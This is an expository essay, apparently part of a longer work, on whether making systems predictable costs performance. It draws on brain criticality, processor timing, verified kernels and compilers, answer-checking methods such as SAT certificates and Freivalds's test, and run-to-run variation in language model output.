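Experimenters can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a living brain, so they miss most of the spikes that a recorded spike causes. A simple count therefore greatly underestimates *σ*. In a simulated network with a true *σ* of 0.98, the usual method gives 0.21 from 50 neurons and 0.002 from one.

Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, get around this problem by measuring how strongly current activity predicts activity *k* steps later. In their model, the strength of this relation is *bσ<sup>k</sup>*. Recording only some of the neurons reduces *b* but doesn't change the rate at which the relation weakens as *k* increases, so they can estimate *σ* from that rate.

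In *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) applied the method to recordings from rats, cats and monkeys. With steps of 4 milliseconds, *σ* ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.98. At 0.98, which is 2% below the critical value, the average effect of an extra spike halves about every 34 steps (140 milliseconds), and a network amplifies a small, steady input about 50 times. At 0.9999 it would amplify the same input 10,000 times. Wilting and Priesemann suggest that the cortex keeps this distance from criticality because it provides sensitivity with a safety margin against seizures. They can't rule out that the cortex instead gets as close to criticality as its size and inputs allow.

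Even with this margin, total activity fluctuates widely. They estimate that the variance of the network's total spike count is about 40 times the mean over 4 milliseconds and about 4,000 times the mean over several seconds. For independent neurons, the variance would roughly equal the mean.

The branching ratio also seems to vary with the state of the brain. In one experiment, activity in the visual cortex of awake mice died out within about 12 milliseconds after researchers silenced its input. This corresponds to a ratio of about 0.72 and an average avalanche of fewer than four spikes. Under anaesthesia, activity lasted for hundreds of milliseconds.

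### Power laws without criticality

Much of the evidence that brains are critical consists of power laws like those Beggs and Plenz found. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* (Klaus, Yu and Plenz, 2011) showed that a power law fits avalanche sizes significantly better than several other common distributions do, but a good fit does not show what produced the pattern.

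Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2017 that power laws can arise without criticality. They found power laws in simulated networks that fired irregularly and were not near a critical point. The power laws remained when they replaced the neurons with units that did not interact but whose firing rates rose and fell together.

Some researchers therefore look for a relation between the exponents. If avalanche sizes have the exponent −*α* and durations −*β*, the average size of avalanches that last a time *T* should be proportional to *T* <sup>(*β*−1)/(*α*−1)</sup> at criticality. With Beggs and Plenz's exponents, the power is 2, so avalanches that last twice as long should be four times as large on average. The neuroscientist Keith Hengen accepted in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise",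 but he called this relation the only true signature of criticality so far. Touboul and Destexhe had already found the same kind of scaling in their non-critical networks, so the relation is not conclusive evidence of criticality either.

### Criticality as a set point

Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew made the broadest case for criticality in a 2025 review. They argued that it is a set point for the brain, like a thermostat's target temperature, and that development, learning and sleep all help the brain return to it. Their preprint, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, draws on about 140 datasets. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen says that waking activity moves the brain away from criticality and that sleep restores it.

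The best evidence for a set point comes from disturbing a network and observing its recovery. Hengen and colleagues reported in 2019 that closing one of a rat's eyes disrupted the signs of criticality in its visual cortex, but these signs returned over about two days. In a simulation by Ikeda and colleagues, an hour of repeated stimulation pushed a network of 100 neurons away from criticality, and the network recovered within two hours after the stimulation stopped.

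These recoveries show that something regulates the network, but not that the network computes best at *σ* = 1. A brain regulated toward *σ* = 0.98 would also recover from disturbances. According to Nautilus' *Do brains operate at a tipping point*, the physicists Mauro Copelli and Pedro Carelli accept that recordings from awake mice challenge the idea that the brain tends to operate near criticality, though Copelli notes that the mice may have slept badly during the experiment.

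### Which tasks benefit

In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity* (2019), Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues directly tested whether criticality improves performance. They used a chip with 32 electronic neurons whose connections adjusted themselves. The network settled close to criticality when external input was weak and further below it when input was strong. The chip received a stream of bits, and a simple classifier had to work out the sum of the last few bits from the activity of 16 neurons.

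The network was best at adding the last 5 bits of its input when it was well away from criticality. It was best at adding the last 25 bits when it was close to criticality, because its activity then preserved traces of earlier input for longer. Those traces help with a long sum but interfere with a short one, where they are irrelevant. The best setting therefore depends on the task, even though general measures of the network's capacity all peaked near criticality.

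This experiment gives the tradeoff claim some support. The networks had the same number of neurons, and their connections adjusted to keep each neuron at about 20 spikes per second. On the 25-bit task, the near-critical network performed better with similar resources, and its activity also varied more from trial to trial. But Cramer and colleagues scored performance by how much information the classifier's answers gave about the correct sum, so an observer who knew the input could predict those answers better when the network was near criticality. The result is also weak evidence about brains or large AI models because it comes from a very small network.

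### Training on complex patterns

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in language models. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict the next rows of different elementary cellular automata. They then trained only the input and output layers of each model on new tasks. One task was to continue a sequence of shapes that moved, rotated and changed colour, and another was to predict the next move in games between strong chess players.

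Models trained on complex automata generally learned the shape task faster than those trained on uniform or repeating ones. Models trained on automata like rule 110, whose patterns are neither repetitive nor chaotic, had the best chess results. Those trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the harder tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that these rules may be too random to predict.

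That explanation is doubtful. Every elementary automaton is easy to predict one step ahead, because a table with eight entries gives each cell's next colour. Rules 105 and 150 also have the same kind of shortcut as rule 90. Under rule 150, a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black, and its colour after 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps depends on only three cells of the starting row. The patterns of rules 105 and 150 may be effectively random for a model that has not learned the shortcut, but they are not inherently hard to predict.

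In this experiment, the "edge of chaos" also describes the training data rather than the activity of the trained network. The models were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The results suggest that moderately complex data can make a model more capable, but they don't show that a capable model must be unstable. The same distinction between training data and network activity applies to *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which uses automata whose update rule is a neural network.

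### From neurons to behaviour

Small differences inside a brain can affect what an animal does. Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht stimulated a single neuron in the whisker area of a rodent's cortex so that it fired a rapid train of spikes. A rat's brain has roughly 200 million neurons, yet *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* reports that the animals could detect the stimulation. But a rapid train is much stronger than one stray spike, and the animals had learned to report it, so the experiment does not show that ordinary fluctuations often change behaviour.

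Sensory input can also suppress the variation. In a detailed simulation of rat cortex, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* found that random releases of chemical signals at synapses quickly made two runs diverge, but weak sensory input temporarily overcame the chaos and made neurons spike at reliable times.

Experiments on living mice point the same way. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons while mice touched objects with their whiskers. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if the spikes occurred at random, and the variation was often as small as possible. (Some variation is unavoidable because spikes come in whole numbers. A neuron that averages 1.3 spikes per touch must sometimes fire once and sometimes twice.)

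How much the remaining variation affects behavior depends on how the brain turns activity into action. Suppose an animal turns left whenever more than 1,000 neurons in some region are active. If a clear stimulus activates 2,000 of them, an avalanche of 50 extra spikes changes the pattern of activity, but the animal still turns left. If an ambiguous stimulus activates 990, the same avalanche can make the animal turn left when it otherwise wouldn't. An observer who knows the stimulus could then predict the animal's choices reliably when the stimulus is clear, but would make more mistakes when it is ambiguous.

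## Conventional computing: fast processors, verified software and checkable answers

Computers give better evidence than brains about how much efficiency a system loses by being predictable, because engineers design them deliberately and can measure them exactly. Techniques that make processors faster have made their timing much harder to guarantee, but some of the software with the most thorough correctness proofs is nearly as fast as competing software.

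### Caches and worst-case time

A processor can add two numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory, so it keeps recently used data in a cache. If the data it needs is in the cache (a hit), it continues almost at once. Otherwise (a miss), it has to wait for main memory. *Fast and exact analysis for LRU caches* (2018) repeats the often-quoted figure that a miss takes 100 times as long as a hit.

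Suppose a hit takes 1 cycle of the processor's clock and a miss takes 100. In an example from *Timed Automata for Modelling Caches and Pipelines* (2015), a program needs items 1, 2, 3 and then 1 again, and the cache starts empty. If the cache has room for three items, there are three misses and one hit, which take 301 cycles. If it has room for two and evicts the least recently used item, item 3 replaces item 1, so all four requests miss and take 400 cycles.

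The difference grows if the program goes through the three items 1,000 times. If the cache has room for three, only the first three reads are misses, and the total is 3,297 cycles. If it has room for two, it evicts each item just before the program needs it again, so every read is a miss and the total is 300,000 cycles. The program gives the same answer either way, but the delay could matter a great deal if the program controls a car's brakes.

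A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on any input, from any starting state of the hardware. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that no method can find an upper limit for every program, because that would solve the halting problem. Real-time programmers avoid this by limiting every loop in advance. When the paper was written, most of industry relied on timing many runs, which gives no guarantee because the slowest case may not be among them. Analysing the program together with a model of the processor gives a safe limit, but it may be far too high.

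Such an analysis sorts memory reads into those that always hit, those that always miss, and those it can't classify. If the cache has room for three items, the analysis can prove that every read after the first three will hit. But if a program on another core, a separate computing unit of the same chip, shares the cache and may evict anything at any time, the analysis must allow for 3,000 misses, even if the analyzed program nearly always finishes in about 3,300 cycles. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) calculates how much this interference can add to the worst-case times of small test programs.

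In this simple model, a shared cache doesn't worsen the guaranteed maximum running time. The program would always take 300,000 cycles without a cache. With a shared one it takes at most that many and usually far fewer, so its timing is less predictable only because most runs finish sooner.

### When a hit is worse than a miss

Real processors can behave worse than this model, because a faster step sometimes makes the whole run slower. Suppose a program is about to reach a branch, where it can continue in one of two ways. If its next instruction is missing from the cache, the processor waits 100 cycles, and by then the branch's direction has been determined. If the instruction is in the cache, the processor predicts the direction without waiting and starts loading instructions from that side. A wrong prediction might waste 100 cycles on useless instructions, which also push a useful one out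 of the cache, and reloading that one takes another 100. The cache hit then causes twice as much delay as the miss. Wilhelm and colleagues report that researchers observed this kind of timing anomaly on a real processor, the Motorola ColdFire 5307.

Engineers analysing such a processor have to follow both possibilities when they can't tell whether a read will hit or miss the cache, rather than assume a miss. With 30 undecided reads, there can be about a billion combinations. *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* (Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues, 2025) also describes amplification anomalies, in which a delay of 100 cycles in one place delays the whole program by more than 100. Engineers then can't find a safe limit on the program's running time by adding up the delays from each part of the processor.

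### What predictable processors cost

Some designers have removed these interactions. Hahn and Reineke (2018), in *Design and Analysis of SIC*, present a processor core that uses main memory strictly in program order and never guesses at branches. In an example from Rouizi and colleagues, the strict order makes a pair of instructions take 13 cycles instead of 9. Hahn and Reineke report a much smaller loss over whole programs, with SIC only about 6–7% slower than a conventional core of the same general type. They also report that worst-case analysis becomes orders of magnitude faster. Another core, MINOTAuR, allows limited guessing. According to *Speculative Execution and Timing Predictability in an Open Source RISC-V Core*, it is 10% slower on average than the core it is based on.

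SIC is less predictable than its designers thought when they described it as free of timing anomalies. Rouizi and colleagues found that it can still amplify delays, but they also proved that a cache hit on SIC never leads to a longer run than a miss would.

Both comparisons involve fairly simple processors. A laptop's processor reorders hundreds of instructions and constantly relies on predictions, and giving up these techniques would reduce its speed by far more than 10%. Platzer (2023) reports in *Predictable and Performant Computer Architectures* that the predictable designs traditionally used in real-time systems are too slow for today's demanding workloads. So there is a tradeoff between average speed and a provable limit on running time.

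Whether that tradeoff reduces an agent's performance depends on the agent's deadlines. Suppose a fast processor usually finishes a control task in 0.2 milliseconds, but engineers can prove only that it takes at most 0.9. A more predictable processor usually takes 0.25 milliseconds and provably never takes more than 0.3. If several such tasks must all finish within 1 millisecond, engineers can guarantee that the predictable processor will finish three of them, but that the fast one will finish only one.

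Part of the difficulty is that a program in any widely used programming language counts as correct however long it takes, as Lee (2016) points out in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*. He recommends processors whose timing programmers can control. One such design, PRET, takes instructions from several programs in turn and favours memory that the programs manage themselves over caches. This keeps programs from delaying one another. The processor stays busy as long as enough programs are running, but each runs more slowly than it would alone.

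### A verified kernel

Proving what a program does has required giving up much less speed than proving how long it takes. Such a proof doesn't need to follow every run. Rushby's *Opportunities for Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* gives the example of a program that sets *y* to 1 and then repeats a loop. If *x* is positive, the program adds *x* to *y*, and otherwise subtracts *x* from *y*. It then divides 1 by *y*. Whatever *x* is, *y* never gets smaller, so the program never divides by zero (provided *y* doesn't outgrow the computer's number format). A property that every step preserves, such as "*y* is positive", is called an invariant.

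The best-known large program with a proof of this kind is the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices, so an error in it can compromise everything else. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer-checked proof that seL4's source code behaves as its formal specification requires. Further proofs show that the compiled machine code matches the source code, and that one program can't read or change another's data without permission.

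When several programs were ready to run, the original specification required only that the kernel pick one of them or stay idle. The proof therefore bounded the kernel's behaviour without predicting its choice. This did not guarantee secrecy, because a kernel could satisfy the specification and still leak a secret bit by running one program when the bit was 0 and another when it was 1. To rule this out, Klein and colleagues had to make the specification determine every such choice, which took 18.5 person-months. Here a useful bound did depend on a form of exact predictability, though achieving it mainly required more labour.

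A microkernel's speed depends heavily on how quickly it passes messages between programs. In Klein and colleagues' tests, the verified kernel, seL4, took 227 cycles to deliver an empty message. OKL4, an unverified microkernel, took 206 cycles using hand-written machine instructions, and the fastest unverified version of seL4 took 188. The verified kernel was therefore about 10% slower than OKL4 and 21% slower than the fastest seL4. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but each new optimisation needs a new proof, and the gains are often small.

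Unverified code can also be faster partly because it contains mistakes. An early version of seL4 delivered a message in 224 cycles, but the proof revealed that the code mishandled rare cases. Adding the missing checks raised the time to 259 cycles, and later optimisation reduced it to 227. Proofs can also simplify optimisation. In one case, the invariants showed that a change of about 20 lines could be made with only one.

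Earlier projects lost much more speed. In the 1970s, simplifying a Unix kernel enough to make verification feasible also made it about ten times slower, and the later Verisoft project accepted a roughly hundredfold slowdown. The results for seL4 show that verification does not inherently require such slowdowns, which came from particular methods and designs.

seL4 did lose more on response time. Its proven limit for responding to an interrupt, such as a signal from a sensor, was 481 microseconds, although the longest delay observed was 95. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could reach about 60 microseconds if they gave up verification. The kernel would have to be able to pause in more places, and each of these would need invariants that are difficult to prove.

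The main burden was labour. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the correctness proof took 20.5, including 9 spent on general tools. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof took 200,000 lines to verify 7,500 lines of code.

The designers also kept the kernel simple. It checks for interrupts only at chosen points and leaves device drivers and decisions about memory to other programs. Some of these choices helped performance, since earlier kernels in the same family had also avoided interruptions to improve their average speed. But the multicore version is still unverified, which is a serious restriction on modern hardware.

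The proof also assumes, among other things, that the hardware works and the start-up code is correct. The seL4 project reports no functional errors in verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, is still extending them and announced in August that it had completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

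### A verified compiler

CompCert, a compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and his colleagues, translates C programs into machine code and comes with a proof that the translation preserves the programs' behaviour. Leroy reported in 2009 that his test programs ran about 7% slower when compiled with CompCert than with the popular compiler GCC at GCC's first level of optimisation, and 12% slower than at its second. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, partly because each one needs a proof.

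In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested compilers by feeding them random programs and comparing the results. They found more than 325 bugs. According to seL4's account of the experiment, they spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its latest version was the only compiler in which they found no wrong translations. They had earlier found a few errors in parts of CompCert that its correctness proof didn't cover.

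### How far AI has cut the labour

AI agents can now write much of this kind of proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software and prove properties of it, and an automatic prover checked whether each proof was complete. He estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand. With the same saving, the 11 person-years spent on seL4's correctness proof alone would fall to between three and seven person-months.

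Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's (2026) title gives the scale of the effort: *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how agents proved key security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal.

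The Signal proofs apply to the program's existing machine code, so its users get a guarantee without any loss of speed. The guarantee is narrower than seL4's because it covers selected security properties, not everything the program does. Still, the proofs show that developers can sometimes make a program fast first and prove properties of it afterwards.

### Unpredictable search

Engineers can also check each answer a program gives instead of proving the program correct. This works well for SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a set of true-or-false conditions hold at once. Engineers use them to find errors in chips and software. The problem is NP-complete, but Rushby describes solvers as "amazingly fast in practice (most of the time)".

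In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues ran randomized solvers many times on the same problem. Many runs finished quickly, but some took vastly longer. Such running times are called heavy-tailed, meaning that very long runs are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the probability that a run lasts longer than *t* seconds is 1/√*t*, for *t* of at least 1. Half the runs then finish within 4 seconds, but 1% take longer than 10,000 seconds and one in 1,000 takes longer than 11 days. The average running time in this example is infinite, though a real solver's would be finite because it would eventually run out of possibilities to try.

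Gomes and colleagues showed that restarting can remove the long runs. If the solver in this example restarts with new random choices every 4 seconds, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The average total time is then less than 8 seconds, and the chance of needing more than 80 seconds is below one in a million. Restarting makes the solver both faster and more predictable, contrary to the claimed tradeoff.

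It doesn't help with problems on which every run is long. The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis has a far better proven limit on running time than practical SAT solvers do, but Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it will never beat the standard method in practice. Engineers who want speed would therefore choose a SAT solver with a weaker guarantee on running time.

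### Checking the solver's answer

Anyone can check a solver's solution, regardless of how the solver found it. Rushby gives an example with four conditions: *A* or *B* is true, *C* or *D* is true, *E* is true, and *A*, *D* and *E* are not all true. A solver might return a solution in which *A*, *C* and *E* are true and *D* is false. Checking it only requires looking at each condition once.

If there is no solution, the solver can write a log of its reasoning. Suppose the conditions are "*A* or *B*", "*A* or not *B*", "not *A* or *B*" and "not *A* or not *B*". The log's first line might be "*A* must be true". The checker tests this by setting *A* to false. The first condition then requires *B* to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the line is correct. With *A* true, the other two conditions contradict each other in the same way, so no solution exists. The checker does not have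 to choose what to try next, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver.

Logs can be very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to prove that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured either red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof filled 200 terabytes. Nobody knows a format in which every unsolvable set of conditions has a short proof, and most specialists doubt that one exists. So there may be no short certificate when an efficient solver reports that a set of conditions is unsolvable, although any solution it finds is itself a short certificate.

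### Freivalds's check in detail

A certificate isn't always necessary. Freivalds's test, which compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr* for a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, can check a matrix product without any extra information. Suppose

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8] and *C* = [19 22; 43 51],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry of *C* should be 50. If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the test finds the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the test misses it. Of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error, and (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't.

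If *C* is wrong, at least half the vectors reveal the error. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose its entry in row *i* and column *j* isn't zero. We can pair the vectors that differ only in position *j*. Within each pair, the *i*th entry of *Dr* differs by that nonzero amount, so it can't be zero for both vectors, and at least one of them reveals the error.

Each trial needs three products of a matrix and a vector, or about 3*n*² multiplications. Twenty trials bring the chance of missing an error below one in a million. For *n* = 10,000, they take 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method, so checking adds about 0.6% to the work. The check is equally reliable if the product comes from a noisy chip or a program that nobody understands. But the checker has to keep *r* secret until it has received *C*. Anyone who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could put any numbers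 in the second column of *C* without being detected.

Checking an answer can take less computation than finding one because the checker tests one proposed answer, whereas the solver may have to consider many or build the answer from scratch. Engineers can use a check whenever it takes less computation than their best solver, even without a proof that P and NP differ.

### Questioning an untrusted program

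A checker can verify even more if it may ask the program questions. Suppose a program claims that the values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy*, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, add up to 4. The checker can test this as follows:

1. It asks for the sum *h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula. The program sends 4*x*, and the checker confirms that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 4.
2. It picks a random number, say 5, and asks for *g*(5, *y*). The program sends 5 + 10*y*. The values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 are 5 and 15, which add up to *h*(5) = 20, as they should.
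3. It picks another random number, say 7, and calculates *g*(5, 7) itself. The answer is 75, which matches 5 + 10 × 7.

If the program had claimed that the total was 6, it would have had to send a wrong formula for *h*. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the checker's random number would almost certainly leave the program with another false claim to support, and the last step would expose it. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> values to add up, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of *g*. (In practice, the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.)

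Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include deciding who can force a win in many board games with a limited number of moves. In principle, a powerful program could therefore convince a weak checker that it will win, even if the checker could not predict any of its moves.

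The program still has to find the answer, and producing evidence of this kind usually takes many times as much computation as finding the answer alone. This gives the tradeoff claim some support, because an agent that must justify every calculation this way will be slower than one that doesn't have to.

### Mathematical proofs

AI models now work on famous mathematical problems by combining unpredictable search with strict checking, often using Lean to verify every step of their proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's direction. In his post on Optiland, Fortnow mentions a formal AI proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was still far from filling in the details of his proofs,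 and that he didn't imagine it would soon find the proofs itself.

Writing a proof that a machine can check takes extra work, as Computational Complexity illustrates with a well-known theorem about BPP. The argument needs *n<sup>k</sup>*2<sup>−*n*</sup> to be less than 1, which is false for some small values of *n*, so the formal version has to treat short inputs separately. It also has to prove that a computer can combine a few simple operations in polynomial time. Fortnow left this out when he explained the proof to human readers because it is so obvious, but it is very laborious to formalise. The proof therefore takes longer to write, but the AI can still search for ideas in any way.

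### Who checks the checker

A checker is also a program, so it has to be checked too, and so does whatever checks it. Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that because of this regress, a proof can only become more likely to be correct, never completely certain. He adds that the last verifier is usually a person, whose own reasoning nobody can verify.

The usual reply is to keep the part people must trust very small. Isabelle, the proof checker behind seL4, passes every step through a small central program. A mistake elsewhere in Isabelle may block a correct proof, but it can't make a false one pass. Isabelle can also write out a proof for a separate, simple checker. In the Signal project, agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to examine only the specifications and processor descriptions it depends on, which total about 26,000 lines, or 0.4%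 as many.

This doesn't remove all doubt, because even a small checker can contain an error and hardware can fail. Several checkers are safer than one, as long as their mistakes are mostly independent. The regress of checking each checker doesn't support the tradeoff claim, because it applies equally to fast programs, slow programs and long division on paper.

### What a certificate leaves out

In practice, a formal statement may also fail to express what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and model. Philipp needed tests and human review to find some defects in his agents' software that the prover had missed. A proof that a program never crashes, for example, doesn't show that it encrypts messages correctly.

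Rushby gives the example of a car whose doors should unlock after a crash. His checking tool proves that they do, provided the user doesn't press "close" during or after the crash. When he allows the user to press "close" at the moment of the crash, the tool finds a case in which the doors stay locked. The first proof was correct, but an engineer who relied on it alone could have sold a car that traps its passengers.

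Many of an agent's effects can't be certified this way. A route planner can prove that its route is the shortest on its map by listing the distance from the start to every junction. A checker then confirms that no single road would shorten any of those distances. But no calculation can show that the map is up to date, and if a bridge on the route closed this morning, the driver will be late even though the proof is correct.

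## Do more capable AI models behave less predictably?

A route can come with a certificate that it is the shortest because people can define "shortest" exactly. Most requests to a language model, such as "write a polite reply to this complaint", have no exact definition of a correct answer, so developers mostly learn how a model behaves by running it many times. These runs show how much speed a model loses if it must give identical output each time it receives the same input, and whether more capable models are harder to predict than less capable ones.

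### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so it should always give the same answer to the same prompt, but in practice its answers often vary.

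The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model performs billions of additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses and therefore the text it builds on from there.

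*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that a language model can answer the same prompt differently mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. To keep all of a graphics chip's cores busy, the software divides long sums differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the chips themselves, because their cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. But a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

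The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

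### What repeatable answers cost

The repeatable software is slower because it can't always divide the work in the fastest way. On one graphics chip, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the standard software. It took 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is still 62% longer than the standard software. The tradeoff claim is about equally competent systems, and this comparison fits it because every run used the same model.

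LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported a smaller slowdown, averaging 34%, for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so users can reproduce an answer even at a higher temperature.

*LLM-42* (2026) measured a loss of up to 56% for SGLang's repeatable mode and proposed that the server instead write tokens quickly, then check them in a fixed order and rewrite any that don't match. Checking many tokens together is 10 to 100 times more efficient than writing them one by one, and more than half of the requests needed no rewriting. An operator can also limit the checks to requests that need to be repeatable. But *CoRun* (2026) found this method slower than ordinary repeatable software when every request must be repeatable, and instead pads batches to a fixed size.

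*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the developers of this major Chinese model made its calculations repeatable with "minimal performance overhead". In most situations, they had to give up a technique for speeding up small batches, which they accept may reduce performance. By November 2026, *Detent* (2026) described repeatable operation at "near-stock speed". Most of the original slowdown therefore came from unoptimised software, as it did in early verified operating systems. Nothing in these results suggests that the slowdown grows with a model's ability.

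An auditor may be able to avoid even this loss. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that ordinary software gives identical results for identical inputs if the chip type, the software, the number format and the division of the model among chips stay the same. An operator could record these conditions and the contents of each batch, and let an auditor repeat any suspicious run. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the programs that schedule requests and store intermediate results must also behave consistently. But repeating a run takes about as much computation as the original.

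### Fewer digits

Storing numbers with fewer digits also saves computation. Many models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps two or three decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size.

The most sensitive model had 7 billion parameters and reasoned at length before answering. On 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems. The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, its accuracy and answer lengths were the same in every set-up. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged at some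 point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits but calculate in 32. This uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge, but every calculation still uses the slower format. Switching formats can also change a model's answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model gave the same answers every time it ran in BF16, but they scored only 41% on a measure of agreement with its answers in another 16-bit format.

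Using fewer digits therefore saves time and memory but makes a model's exact output less predictable. Statistical predictability falls much less. When Yuan and colleagues let the models choose tokens at random and averaged 64 runs of the competition problems, accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across set-ups for all four models.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

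Rounding explains why one model varies, but not whether stronger models vary more. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by running models many times on the same question and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ. Suppose the correct answer is 10. If a model answers 13 and 15 equally often, its average is 14, so its squared bias is 16, its variance is 1 and its error is 17. If another model answers 6 and 14 equally often, its average is correct, but its variance is 16. The two models are about equally inaccurate, but variance accounts for 6% of the first model's error and all of the second's. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar formula based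 on the probabilities of the answers.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually running each one at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between runs. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were much less consistent but about equally accurate.

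The runs that used more computation were less predictable and no better, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the claimed tradeoff. Longer reasoning may not be the cause, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may both write more and give a more erratic answer.

Extra computation did help when the experimenters added it deliberately. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy and slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for all but Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. In tests with OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers cut it to about a thirty-second but took 32 times as much computation. An agent can't always do this. It can draft an email 32 times and choose the most typical version, but it can't average the effects of an action such as sending the email.

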